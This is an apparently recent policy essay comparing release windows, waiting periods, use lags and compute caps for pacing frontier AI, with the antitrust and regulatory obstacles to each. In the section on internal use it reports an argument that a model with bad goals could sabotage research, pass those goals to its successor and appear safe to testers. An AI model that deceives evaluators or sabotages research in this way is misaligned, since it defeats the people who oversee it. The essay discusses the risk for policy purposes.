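A developer that has missed a window could call its new model an update. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a forum post about spacing out releases, would count only "the first public deployment of a model that exceeds agreed capability or compute thresholds" and exempt minor updates and patches. A model's name is no guide to whether it is an update, since Fable 5.1 and 5.2 were both new releases with their own safety documents. Measured ability is a better test, but a developer could release several updates in a row that each stay just below the threshold, so the rule would have to compare each update with the version released at the last window. The rule would also have to cover improvements to an existing model, such as letting it think for longer. Repairs to safety faults would need an exemption so that users such as hospitals don't have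 to wait for the next window to get them.

Limited previews are harder to reconcile with a common release date. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a model of when developers should give defenders early access, the benefit comes from the gap between defenders and attackers, so raising both to the same higher level doesn't help. A strict release window would deliberately close that gap. Previews also reveal problems that tests miss, as they did for both Anthropic and OpenAI. *Proposal*, a forum post on a "Glasswing Standard", would instead base a standard release process on Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview.

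Release windows and limited previews can probably coexist. Qi finds that developers cut the limited-release stage short when being first is worth a lot, because they lose customers every week it lasts. A developer that can't sell to the public before July 1 anyway loses much less by running a careful preview in May. However, developers could expand previews from fifty partners one year to their ten thousand best customers the next. Restricting previews to testing and defence, and banning developers from charging for them, would make that less likely.

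A release window doesn't stop a developer from using its own model internally before release. According to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its reasoning model o1 secret for ten months. Developers now release models fairly soon after testing them, and Redwood Research thinks this is largely because of competition. Release windows would bring back some of the old delay. A developer that finished a model on July 2 could use it to build the next one for nearly six months while nobody outside had it. Its research lead over rivals might then grow, even though it had no lead with customers.

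*Rolling Thresholds* deals with part of this by proposing limits on the size of training runs as well as set release dates. One commenter replied that a developer whose methods suddenly improved could stay under the limit and would be tempted to keep the result for its own use.

### Models that don't wait

A country that sets release windows on its own can control releases only within its borders. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examines 375 language model releases by four American companies and reports that the companies sometimes released new models late in the EU and UK, or not at all. A developer could likewise respond to a British window by selling a model in America in March and in Britain in July. British customers would get competing models at the same time, but the window would hardly change how fast developers worked.

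Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the other gap in common release dates. Epoch AI found that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Its *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in cyberattack and defence. Another comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten on tests with private questions. The private tests are probably the better guide, since developers can't train on the answers.

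With release windows six months apart, a finished model waits three months on average. If open-weight developers abroad kept their present pace, this delay would use up most of a four-month lead over them, or about a third of a nine-month lead. They might slow down somewhat, because they learn partly by studying released models, but relying on that would be risky.

Even a foreign developer willing to follow common release dates would need to know which date counts as the release. The Chinese company Moonshot opened its Kimi K3 to online users on July 16, 2026, and published the weights eleven days later. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends recording separate dates for the announcement, online access, publication of the weights and actual use by different groups. The date the weights are published should probably matter most for a release window, because a developer can't recall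 weights that people have already downloaded but can still switch off an online service.

### Sharing the lead instead of delaying it

A rule could give the leader's advances to its rivals instead of making the leader wait. Gan considers an ideal case in which every developer immediately publishes what it discovers about making models more capable. No developer can get ahead, so there is no reward for speed. Each of the three developers also has to count all of the danger it adds instead of a third, because it can't arrive sooner without making the other two arrive sooner as well.

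In Gan's example, developers that share everything slow to the same pace as under a common rule. However, Gan sets the shared pace by the developers' *average* research effort, so three developers that pool their work go no faster than one. Real developers would go faster by sharing, because they would avoid duplicating a lot of work. Gan also acknowledges that developers would publish late and keep some work private, and that foreign rivals would learn from whatever they published.

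Internal model transparency is a less demanding proposal from 2026. A developer would have to offer a new model to researchers at competing developers once its own staff could use it. A company with the best coding model can use it to improve the rest of its research, so rivals have to build something similar or fall behind. If they could all use the model, owning it would no longer give anyone a research advantage. The proposal therefore addresses private use, which release windows don't. It would also let safety teams at other companies examine a model months before the public got it.

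There are serious objections to wider access. It makes theft easier, and a rival could train its own model on the answers. Models in internal use may lack the safeguards added for the public, so more people would be able to misuse them. Limiting access to named researchers and checking their requests would reduce these risks, but the developer would then see its competitors' research questions. The developer could also offer rivals a weakened version or charge an absurd price, and a regulator would have to detect this.

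Sharing could also bring companies that had dropped out back into the race. In Gan's model, where developers keep their findings private, adding a third developer to a two-developer race shortens the time before AI outdoes human scientists from 28 months to 18 and raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. Access to one another's tools would give developers less reason to race, but that might not offset the effect of an extra competitor.

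Finally, the proposal would weaken the incentive to invest. Suppose a better coding model costs $1 billion to build, earns $700 million from customers and gives its developer a research advantage worth $600 million. The developer gains $300 million by building it. If rivals can use it too, the research advantage disappears, and the developer loses $300 million. The proposal is meant to slow this kind of investment, but it would also stop models that would have been safe and useful. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), says that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up. Release windows leave a developer those months, since rivals can't release anything better until the next date. If a developer instead shared its findings as it made them, rivals might catch up sooner.

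## Waiting periods before a new model may be used

A *waiting period* is a fixed minimum time that must pass after a developer registers a model before the model may be used. It starts separately for each model, whereas a release window makes every developer wait for a common date. A *use lag* allows only models older than a set age to be used for a given purpose. Most of the recent proposals for waiting periods and use lags restrict what developers do with their own models, which release windows do not.

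### Public release, internal use and AI research

A delay can apply to public release, to all use by the developer's staff, or only to use in AI research. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that rules focused on public release start too late. Staff could misuse a powerful model, the model could misbehave while they use it, and thieves could steal it even if nobody is using it.

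*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that delaying only public release may do harm. Suppose a developer uses a model with bad goals to automate its AI research, and the model passes those goals on to its successor. By the time anyone tests the successor for release, it may be capable enough to seem safe when it isn't. Meanwhile, outside researchers and the public see only older models, so they are slower to notice how fast AI is improving. The post tentatively recommends delaying public release only if the developer also slows development and internal use.

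This argument is about models that can sabotage research. For a model that mostly helps criminals attack hospitals, public release is the dangerous step, and the post accepts that delaying it probably reduces misuse in the short term. It also accepts that public release speeds up rivals' research, which is plausibly the biggest downside of releasing. So what a regulator should delay depends on which danger it is worried about.

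### Five ways to make developers wait

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes the most detailed waiting period. Before using a new snapshot of a model, a developer would send an auditor a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the exact numbers that make up the snapshot. Staff could then use the snapshot only for safety testing until the wait ended. The wait would initially be 10 calendar days and might later rise to 90, because some problems, such as those of models that work in large groups or on long tasks, take longer to appear.

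The rule would cover a family of models once any snapshot was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named snapshot early to deal with one incident. The developer could keep training during the wait. The rule could also block training, but according to the post, developers would then probably submit fewer snapshots for testing.

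*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, suggests a use lag for AI research only. For that research, developers could use only models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview in late February 2026, so under a nine-month lag they couldn't have used it for AI research until about late November. By then, Anthropic had released three newer models. The lag is meant to slow progress and to delay when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

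Anthropic's chief executive wants a shorter wait. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models with little human help. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days after training a frontier model before using it for AI research (Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It will also delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

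*If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI*, by Brinton, proposes a waiting period with no fixed length. Developers could use a model for their own research only after it had been publicly released. From late February to late September 2026, Anthropic's internal models were about 5 points ahead of its public ones on a capability index. Brinton wants to close that gap so that outsiders can see what developers are using.

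This rule could lead developers to rush public release. Releasing a model would give its developer both customers and permission to use the model for research, so the developer would have more reason than it does now to shorten testing. A developer might also release a model at a prohibitively high price just to get that permission. The rule would work better if someone other than the developer decided when a model was safe to release.

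The forum post *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes a minimum interval between a developer's frontier releases. The interval might start at two weeks and grow by two weeks after each release, up to a maximum of perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. Anthropic already leaves 10 to 12 weeks between releases, so the interval would take about a year to reach 12 weeks and start to slow the company down.

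A long enough interval discourages haste in a way the other four rules don't. A developer that releases an unfinished model in March can't replace it with a better one until June, so it has a reason to finish the model first. But it has just as much reason to make the model more capable as to make it safer.

### The same order, with more time to test

Like a symmetric speed bump, a fixed wait for every developer leaves them in the same order, so most of the reward for being first remains. A nine-month wait somewhat reduces a new model's value for research, because the benefit comes later. At a discount rate of 2% a month, research help worth $100 million today is worth $84 million if it starts in nine months.

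A common wait does change what a developer gains by skipping tests. Let *T* be the number of days the tests take and *D* the length of the wait, and suppose the tests can run during the wait. Without the rule, skipping the tests saves *T* days. With it, skipping them saves only

*T* − *D*,

or nothing if the wait is at least as long as the tests. This is probably the best argument for a common wait, and it holds even though the order of arrival stays the same.

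A waiting period therefore removes the time gained by skipping safety tests only if it lasts at least as long as the tests. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that, under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. It also reports that METR got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before its release and spent three of them on active evaluation. If the tests take four weeks, a developer that skips them can release 18 days earlier under a 10-day wait and two weeks earlier under a 14-day wait, but no earlier under a 60-day wait.

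A developer might still skip the tests to save money or to avoid learning the results, so the law would have to require the tests as well as the waiting period.

A waiting period would also have to allow some realistic use of the model. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes how Jurković's company makes its staff wait a week before installing most new software packages, to avoid any that attackers have hijacked. In its first 12 days, the system refused 71 downloads, and the ones Jurković checked were normal. A rule like this works partly because other companies install the packages straight away and discover the problems. If everybody waited a week and did nothing else, many faults would stay hidden for another week. Anthropic and OpenAI both learned about some of their models' worst behavior by letting staff use them, so safety testing during a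 waiting period should probably include a small amount of closely watched ordinary work.

Critics of Amodei's plan mostly judge it by how much it would slow AI down. When Gould and Bostock tested it in the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep using the best model they are allowed to use, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped to gain an extra year or two. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless.

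These figures come from a single model of events that haven't happened yet, but the reason behind them is convincing. A 60-day wait would slow AI progress only slightly, but it would allow about twice the testing time set out in the EU's code.

### Would developers submit worse models?

Qi argues that a compulsory wait makes AI less safe. Once a developer submits a model, it has to stop improving it, just as a drug company can't change a drug's formula while the regulator is reviewing it. According to Qi, a firm facing a wait submits its model early enough that it can still release on the date when the first firm would have released without any rule. The public then gets a worse model on the same day.

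Qi's proof doesn't support this. A firm that submits at time *a* gets its profits from *a* + *D* onwards, so their value today includes the factor

exp(−*r*(*a* + *D*)) = exp(−*ra*) × exp(−*rD*),

where *r* is the rate at which later profits lose value. To find the submission date, Qi compares the profit from going first with the profit from going second. Both contain exp(−*rD*), which cancels and leaves the same equation as without the wait. The first firm should therefore submit at *t*\*. Qi's appendix carries out this cancellation correctly and then gives the earlier date anyway.

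In the earlier example of two firms, the first to release gets 60% of the market. Without a wait, one firm releases at 5.7 months, the other at 17.9 months, and each earns $233 million. With a three-month wait, if Qi were right, the first firm would submit at 2.7 months and earn $127 million. But a firm that let its rival go first could submit at 17.9 months and earn $219 million, so neither firm would want to go first. Going first earns as much as going second only if the first firm submits at 5.7 months.

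| Rule | First model submitted (month) | First model released (month) | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | n/a | 5.7 | 0.44 |
| Three-month wait, as Qi describes it | 2.7 | 5.7 | 0.24 |
| Three-month wait, recalculated | 5.7 | 8.7 | 0.44 |
| Three-month wait, improvements allowed | 2.7 | 5.7 | 0.44 |

Correcting the submission date also makes waiting slightly better than no rule in Qi's own example. Society's total benefit minus harm is −0.587 without a rule. With a waiting period, it is −1.144 before the correction and −0.576 after it. The advantage over no rule comes only from delaying the harm, so it gives little reason to require a wait.

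Qi also says that if firms could keep improving their models during the wait, they would release later and the models would be better. That doesn't seem right either, because a firm could register an unfinished model three months sooner and still release it on the original date. The firm would submit early, as Qi predicts, but this would do no damage because development would continue. A regulator would therefore need to define what counts as the same model, as annawang's fingerprint does.

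Neither version allows for much benefit from the wait. In Qi's model, quality depends only on how long a firm has worked on an AI model before submitting it, and nobody finds or repairs a fault during the wait. That omits the main reason for a waiting period. If testers find a serious fault on day 20 and the developer repairs it by day 50, the public gets a safer AI model than it would have without the rule.

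Qi's worry could still be justified in some cases. A developer that must wait three months would need to submit its model three months earlier to match a rival that doesn't have to wait, or to meet a launch date it has promised investors. Qi suggests looking for the effect in China, which since August 2023 has required generative AI services to pass a security assessment before deployment. Whether this requirement has lowered the quality of Chinese models is still an open question.

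Drug reviews offer some evidence on the effects of fixed time periods, although there the time limit applies to the examiners. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency accepted target dates for its decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have safety problems later, including withdrawal from the market. The FDA disputed the paper's data, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

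A waiting period sets the minimum time for a review, but it can easily turn into a deadline. If a developer may use its model on day 60 whatever the testers have found, day 60 is the testers' deadline, and they will be tempted to rush difficult cases. An unfinished test should therefore extend the wait, at least for a while.

### Letting tested models through sooner

A speed bump that exempts cancellations protects market makers better than one that delays everybody. A waiting period for AI could likewise delay untested models but exempt safety patches, withdrawals, and models that have passed the stated tests.

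Suppose untested models wait 90 days and the tests take 28. A developer that tests its model can release it on day 28, while one that skips the tests has to hold its model until day 90. More generally, skipping the tests now *costs* a developer

*D* − *T*

days, which is 62 in this case. Under a common 90-day wait, both developers would release on day 90 and the careful one would gain no time. Here it gains a two-month head start.

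Developers would still race, but hiring more testers would become a good way to win. Release windows are meant to shrink the reward for being first, while an asymmetric wait keeps that reward and gives it to whoever finishes testing first. This works only if the wait is longer than the tests.

Safety patches need an exemption from the waiting period, as they would under release windows. The summary of *The Freeze Paradox* (2026), a QCon San Francisco talk by two Netflix employees, describes the problem in ordinary software. When a company stops all changes after a failure, security patches have to wait too, and the delayed changes are released all at once when the freeze ends. Withdrawing a model, or going back to an older one that has already passed, should be even easier than releasing a patch.

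Developers would have several ways to abuse the exemptions:

- A developer could choose easy tests, or train its model on the questions. An outside tester with private questions would make this harder.
- It could test one snapshot and release another. Filing a fingerprint prevents this, but then even a small change made for safety starts a new wait, unless it counts as a patch.
- It could call an upgrade a patch. The exemption could cover only changes that restrict what a model does, such as a stricter filter, with a quick check that the model hasn't become more capable.
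- It could avoid testing a model that it expects to fail, and simply wait out the 90 days.

The last of these is the most serious because the developers with the worst models would have the most reason to do it. A regulator could prevent this by keeping untested models off the market permanently, which would make the waiting period a minimum safety standard.

Qi prefers such a standard to any delay. In the example where the first firm gets a 60% share, suppose a regulator required a quality of 0.70, which takes 12 months of development. Both firms would then release at month 12, because going first would be worth more than waiting to go second. Release windows every six months would lead to the same date, but under the standard, a firm that wasn't ready until month 13 could release then instead of waiting until month 18.

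In Qi's model, the regulator can measure quality exactly and knows how much to require. Real tests are much less reliable, and requiring a high score on a poor test may do little except delay good AI models. Qi points out that the EU has struggled to write the technical standards for its AI Act, and that a standard nobody can define precisely may work as a delay in practice. A minimum standard is probably best for dangers that testers know how to measure, such as help with cyberattacks. For problems that appear only when people use the model, a few weeks of restricted use would be worth having even if the model had passed every test.

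### Older models or fewer chips

A government could also limit how much computing power a developer spends on making its models more capable. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, two of the people behind the nine-month use lag, posting as elifland and romeo (2026), compare it with such a cap. They rate caps as about equally good or slightly better. They think a cap slows research immediately, while a lag has more benefits in the long run. In August, Lifland and colleagues had recommended choosing either a use lag or rules on computing power, but by November the two who wrote the comparison thought combining a lag with a cap would be best if politics allowed it.

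Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely fast progress driven by AI, by about a year. That is roughly three times the delay Gould and Bostock found for a 60-day wait, although the two estimates measure slightly different things. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company that spends 64% of its computing power on capability research cuts that share to 19%. Most of the freed computing power goes to customers, whose share rises from 19% to 51%.

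Whether a use lag or a cap on computing power works better depends on what is driving progress. A use lag keeps the newest AI models from doing research, while a cap limits the chips they use to run and to test their ideas. METR estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half after accounting for the company's growing supply of computing power. This lower estimate favours caps.

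Tadepalli uses a formula in which the speed of progress is proportional to

*labour*^0.55 × *computing power*^0.45.

If a cap reduced computing power for research from 64% of the total to 15%, and the amount of labour stayed the same, research would go at about 52% of its former speed. It would slow down even more in practice, since AI researchers need chips too. But a cap on the *share* weakens as the total grows. If a developer's total computing power doubled every year, 15% of it would equal the original 64% in just over two years.

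Evidence on earlier research is less encouraging for caps. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in two well-known models, and doubts that limits on computing power alone would be enough. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) offers more support for caps. In its model, halving the growth of computing power halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. That result assumes AI can't keep speeding up its own progress through better software alone, but many supporters of caps worry that it can.

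A cap also takes computing power from capability research, though taking some from customers may be enough. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers a developer that moves chips from customers to safety research, mostly early on. In his main example, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The best rule he tested that also cut capability research lowered that chance by less than one additional percentage point for the same loss of service to customers. His figures depend heavily on how much safety research can achieve, but they give a regulator reason to consider what the chips are used for next as well as where they come from.

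A cap is poorly suited to the narrower problem of untested models. It would delay each new model, but a developer that skipped the tests would still release sooner. A cap would help mainly by leaving developers with chips they can't use for capability research but can use to run more safety tests at little extra cost. A waiting period longer than the tests removes the time gained by skipping them, even if it barely slows AI development.

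A waiting period on internal use isn't much easier to check than a cap, though. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that both need audited accounts of how a developer uses its chips, because the developer could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored chips. The web version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) explains how this might work. Developers would log every job, sort them into capability research and other uses, and publish totals every two weeks or so for an auditor to verify. The sorting is difficult because much research makes a model both safer and more capable.

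Mistakes in the accounts probably matter less for a cap than for a use lag. One mislabelled job barely changes a company's percentage, but a use lag could fail if a dozen researchers quietly used the newest model for their most important work.

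## Who could impose a timing rule on AI

An exchange can delay every order because every order passes through its computers. To add its delay, IEX needed a coil of cable and the SEC's approval, but not the agreement of traders. AI models reach their users by many routes, so nobody in AI has quite the same control.

### Looking for AI's exchange

Several kinds of organisation control something that developers need:

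| Who | What they could hold back | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers | Rented computing power | Some developers, such as Google, own their data centres |
| Chip suppliers | New chips | Developers can train and run models on chips they already have |
| App stores | Phone apps | Businesses mostly reach models over the web or through direct connections |
| Large customers | Their own purchases | Other customers can still buy |
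| Insurers | Cover for accidents | A developer can go without cover unless the law requires it |
| A licensing body | Permission to release | It needs a law, and its power ends at the border |

A private company also needs a reason to hold a model back. A cloud provider that turned away a hasty developer would probably lose the business to another provider. Large customers have a better reason, since a bank, for example, suffers if the model it buys is faulty. If the biggest buyers all refused models that hadn't passed certain tests, releasing a model before the tests were finished would bring in much less money. But buyers would mostly ask for tests of risks to themselves, and a bank may not care much whether a model helps somebody make a weapon.

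A licensing body comes closest to an exchange. The FDA could declare first-day applicants tied, and the SEC could launch 11 Bitcoin funds together, because nobody could sell those products without permission. The United States has no such body for AI, but its government has sometimes acted like one. After the export control directive that interrupted access to Fable 5, officials judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar abilities. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had to delay the full release and split it into restricted tiers. So a government can hold back a model at short notice, though Nolan adds that this one did so with few rules and little transparency. A developer can't plan its testing around a delay it learns about in the week of the launch.

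An executive order from June 2026 is more predictable. It asks developers to give the government access to advanced models a month before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). An earlier draft asked for 90 days. If developers comply, the order works much like a waiting period, but if the tests take four weeks, a month leaves almost no time to fix any problems they find.

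### Why exchanges kept the race going

Even an organisation that can end a race may not want to. In early 2019, all 13 US stock exchanges used a continuous order book, according to an abstract reproduced in the blog post *why is it hard for securities exchanges* (2019), although batch auctions had been a well-known proposal for years.

*A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024) explains why no exchange had switched. Exchanges compete hard on trading fees, so they make little from trading. They make money by selling speed, such as faster data feeds and space for a trader's computer beside the exchange's own. Trading firms pay for these because of the race, so an exchange that ended the race would lose part of its income.

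In the earlier example, investors pay $2,000 an hour and trading firms spend all of it on speed. Suppose the exchange collects $600 of that. If it switches to batch auctions, it loses the $600, but investors save so much that it can charge them an extra $1,000 an hour in fees and still attract more of them. It is $400 an hour better off until a rival exchange copies the auctions and charges $900. Exchanges then keep undercutting each other until the extra fees are gone, which leaves the first exchange $600 an hour worse off than if no one had switched. An exchange that expects its rivals to copy it quickly won't switch.

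So the switch can be worth far more to investors than to any exchange, and Budish, Lee and Shim find that this gap can keep an inefficient design in place. Some exchanges have tried speed bumps anyway. The theory fits IEX fairly well, because IEX was a newcomer with no established business selling speed to protect. It fits Cboe less well, though Cboe proposed its delay for only one of its exchanges.

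### Who earns from haste in AI

The obvious counterparts in AI are the companies that sell computing power. Nvidia sells chips to competing developers, and cloud providers rent out the same kind of chips. Some cloud providers also own shares in developers, so they profit if those developers win.

But these suppliers would lose less than an exchange would if the race slowed. A place beside the exchange's computer is nearly worthless once a few microseconds stop mattering, whereas a chip that isn't training the next model can run the current one for customers. Release windows might hardly affect chip sales. Nvidia also doesn't decide when anyone releases a model, so its interest in a faster race matters mainly if it lobbies against a rule.

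Unlike exchanges, developers themselves have a reason to want a common rule. Exchanges profit from the speed race, but developers may be worse off for racing. In the example based on Choi and colleagues' model, two developers that both rushed earned less than they would have by both testing first. However, if companies agreed to slow down together and made more money as a result, they would look very much like a cartel.

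### When rivals agree to wait

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. If two developers agreed to hold back their new models until July 1, each could keep selling its older models without worrying about losing customers to the other's new one. The agreement could be illegal even if both developers used the time for testing.

AI companies that coordinate on timing risk being sued. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports a case filed in September alleging that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development and may have harmed paying subscribers. The allegation doesn't prove that any agreement existed, but it gives company lawyers a reason to keep release dates out of conversations with rivals.

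Good motives may not be a legal defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that engineers who competed on price would cut corners and design unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected this defence because antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition is good, and competitors may not decide otherwise for themselves. Developers who say that competition makes them cut safety tests would be making much the same argument.

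If Congress or an authorised agency set the release dates, developers would avoid the antitrust problem because they would be obeying the law rather than agreeing with one another. They could also lawfully lobby for the rule together. Close public supervision can have a similar effect. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court let exchanges fix brokers' commissions, which would normally be a plain antitrust violation, because Congress had given the SEC authority to oversee those commissions.

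In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for an antitrust exemption so that rivals could coordinate a slower pace. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, and said this was his personal opinion (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, and Law360 summarized the administration's reaction in the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

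Another senior American official was less hostile and said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that remark and says Europe's top antitrust enforcer sees competition as protection against AI's risks rather than a cause of them. The UK's competition authority does not seem to have taken a public position on a joint slowdown.

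Most outside experts also oppose an exemption, but many want clearer guidance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust specialists about an exemption. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives developers more room to work together on safety than the debate suggests. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse, though it too favors some structure for safety talks.

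Developers probably have more room to cooperate on testing than on timing. They can share a method for measuring whether a model can help build a weapon and still be free to compete, but if they agree on a release date, they stop competing on something customers care about. This may partly explain why nearly everything governments and companies have agreed on so far concerns testing.

### What the present rules cover

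President Trump, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (which now owns xAI), and OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and its text leaves open the option of turning its steps into law later (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

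The Accord originally had no deadlines. The companies have since agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire its auditor on December 31 and release a new model the next day, before the auditor had examined anything.

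Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in July 2026, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers under the SEC's supervision. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a body that would test advanced models before deployment. OpenAI also supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would require developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change what companies do unless someone makes the companies fix what the testers find.

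Lawfare's *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* describes a similar body in more detail. The body could require expert red-teaming before release. Developers would fund it, so it could afford good staff. Each developer would have a seat on its board, alongside independent directors approved by a government agency. If membership were compulsory, such a body could also set a waiting period, and government supervision might protect it from antitrust claims.

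Unlike the Accord, state laws are compulsory. California's has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The fixed deadlines in these laws all concern reports and audits, and none makes a developer wait before releasing a model.

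The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Its code of practice roughly indicates how long evaluations should take but sets no common date or fixed waiting period. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the six countries and ten companies that signed the Paris Call in November promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines.

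| Arrangement | Testing | Timing of release |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Internal controls and outside auditors | Nothing |
| June executive order | Government access to advanced models | Asks for a month before publication |
| FINRA-style body (proposed) | Tests before deployment | A wait for the results, if it could enforce one |
| California and New York laws | Published frameworks and test results | No wait |
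| Illinois law | Annual outside audits from 2028 | No wait |
| EU AI Act | Compulsory evaluations | No fixed wait, but guidance on how long tests take |
| Paris Call (voluntary) | Outside testing in some cases | Nothing |

### Audits, lone restraint and common rules

Gan applied his model of three racing developers to the Accord. He argues that audits may make developers do more safety work, but each developer still chooses its own speed and gains just as much from going faster. The table compares several changes, and its middle column applies to all three developers in the first three rows and the two rows for common rules.

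| What happens | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Developers race, with 5% of computing power for safety | 50% | 75% |
| They race, with 10% for safety | 59% | 67.5% |
| They race, with 25% for safety | 75% | 54% |
| One developer cuts its research share to 10% | 46% at the other two | 68% |
| One developer slows to the pace of the best common rule | 35% at the other two | 57% |
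| Best common rule that delays AI by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| Best common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 6% |

When Gan increases safety work, the developers also spend more on capability research, because moving a month faster is now less dangerous. The same happens if audits make safety research more productive. If safety research became a quarter more productive and developers kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%.

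One developer's restraint achieves between 27% and 30% of what the same restraint achieves as a common rule, in the cases Gan tried. Its rivals may not even slow down. When one developer holds back, the others become more likely to win the commercial prize. If *N* is the number of developers, a small act of restraint makes the others slow down only when

*prize* / *what each developer keeps if it loses* > *N*(*N* − 2).

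With three developers, the prize must be worth more than three times what a loser keeps for a slight slowdown by one developer to slow the others. If it is worth less than that, the others speed up. In Gan's main example, the prize is worth exactly three times what a loser keeps, so a slight slowdown by one developer has no effect on the others, though a large one slows them somewhat. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for research is a small slowdown of this kind.

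The table makes a stronger case for audits than Gan's conclusion suggests. If the Accord led all three developers to spend five times as much of their computing power on safety, it would reduce the danger more than one developer's complete restraint would, and about three quarters as much as the common rule with a 12-month limit would. But the Accord requires nothing close to a fivefold increase, and these figures depend on all the guesses in Gan's example, including the 75%.

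### Are tests and reputation enough?

Some people think developers need no timing rule because their customers and their own interests will keep them careful. Trump said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". This view is reasonable in that a developer that causes a disaster loses customers as well as paying damages, which raises the expected cost of skipping tests. In the example where the first developer keeps 65% of the market, both developers would test first if a catastrophe cost them a little over $70 million in lost business on top of the liability, with the lost business split between them in the same way as the liability.

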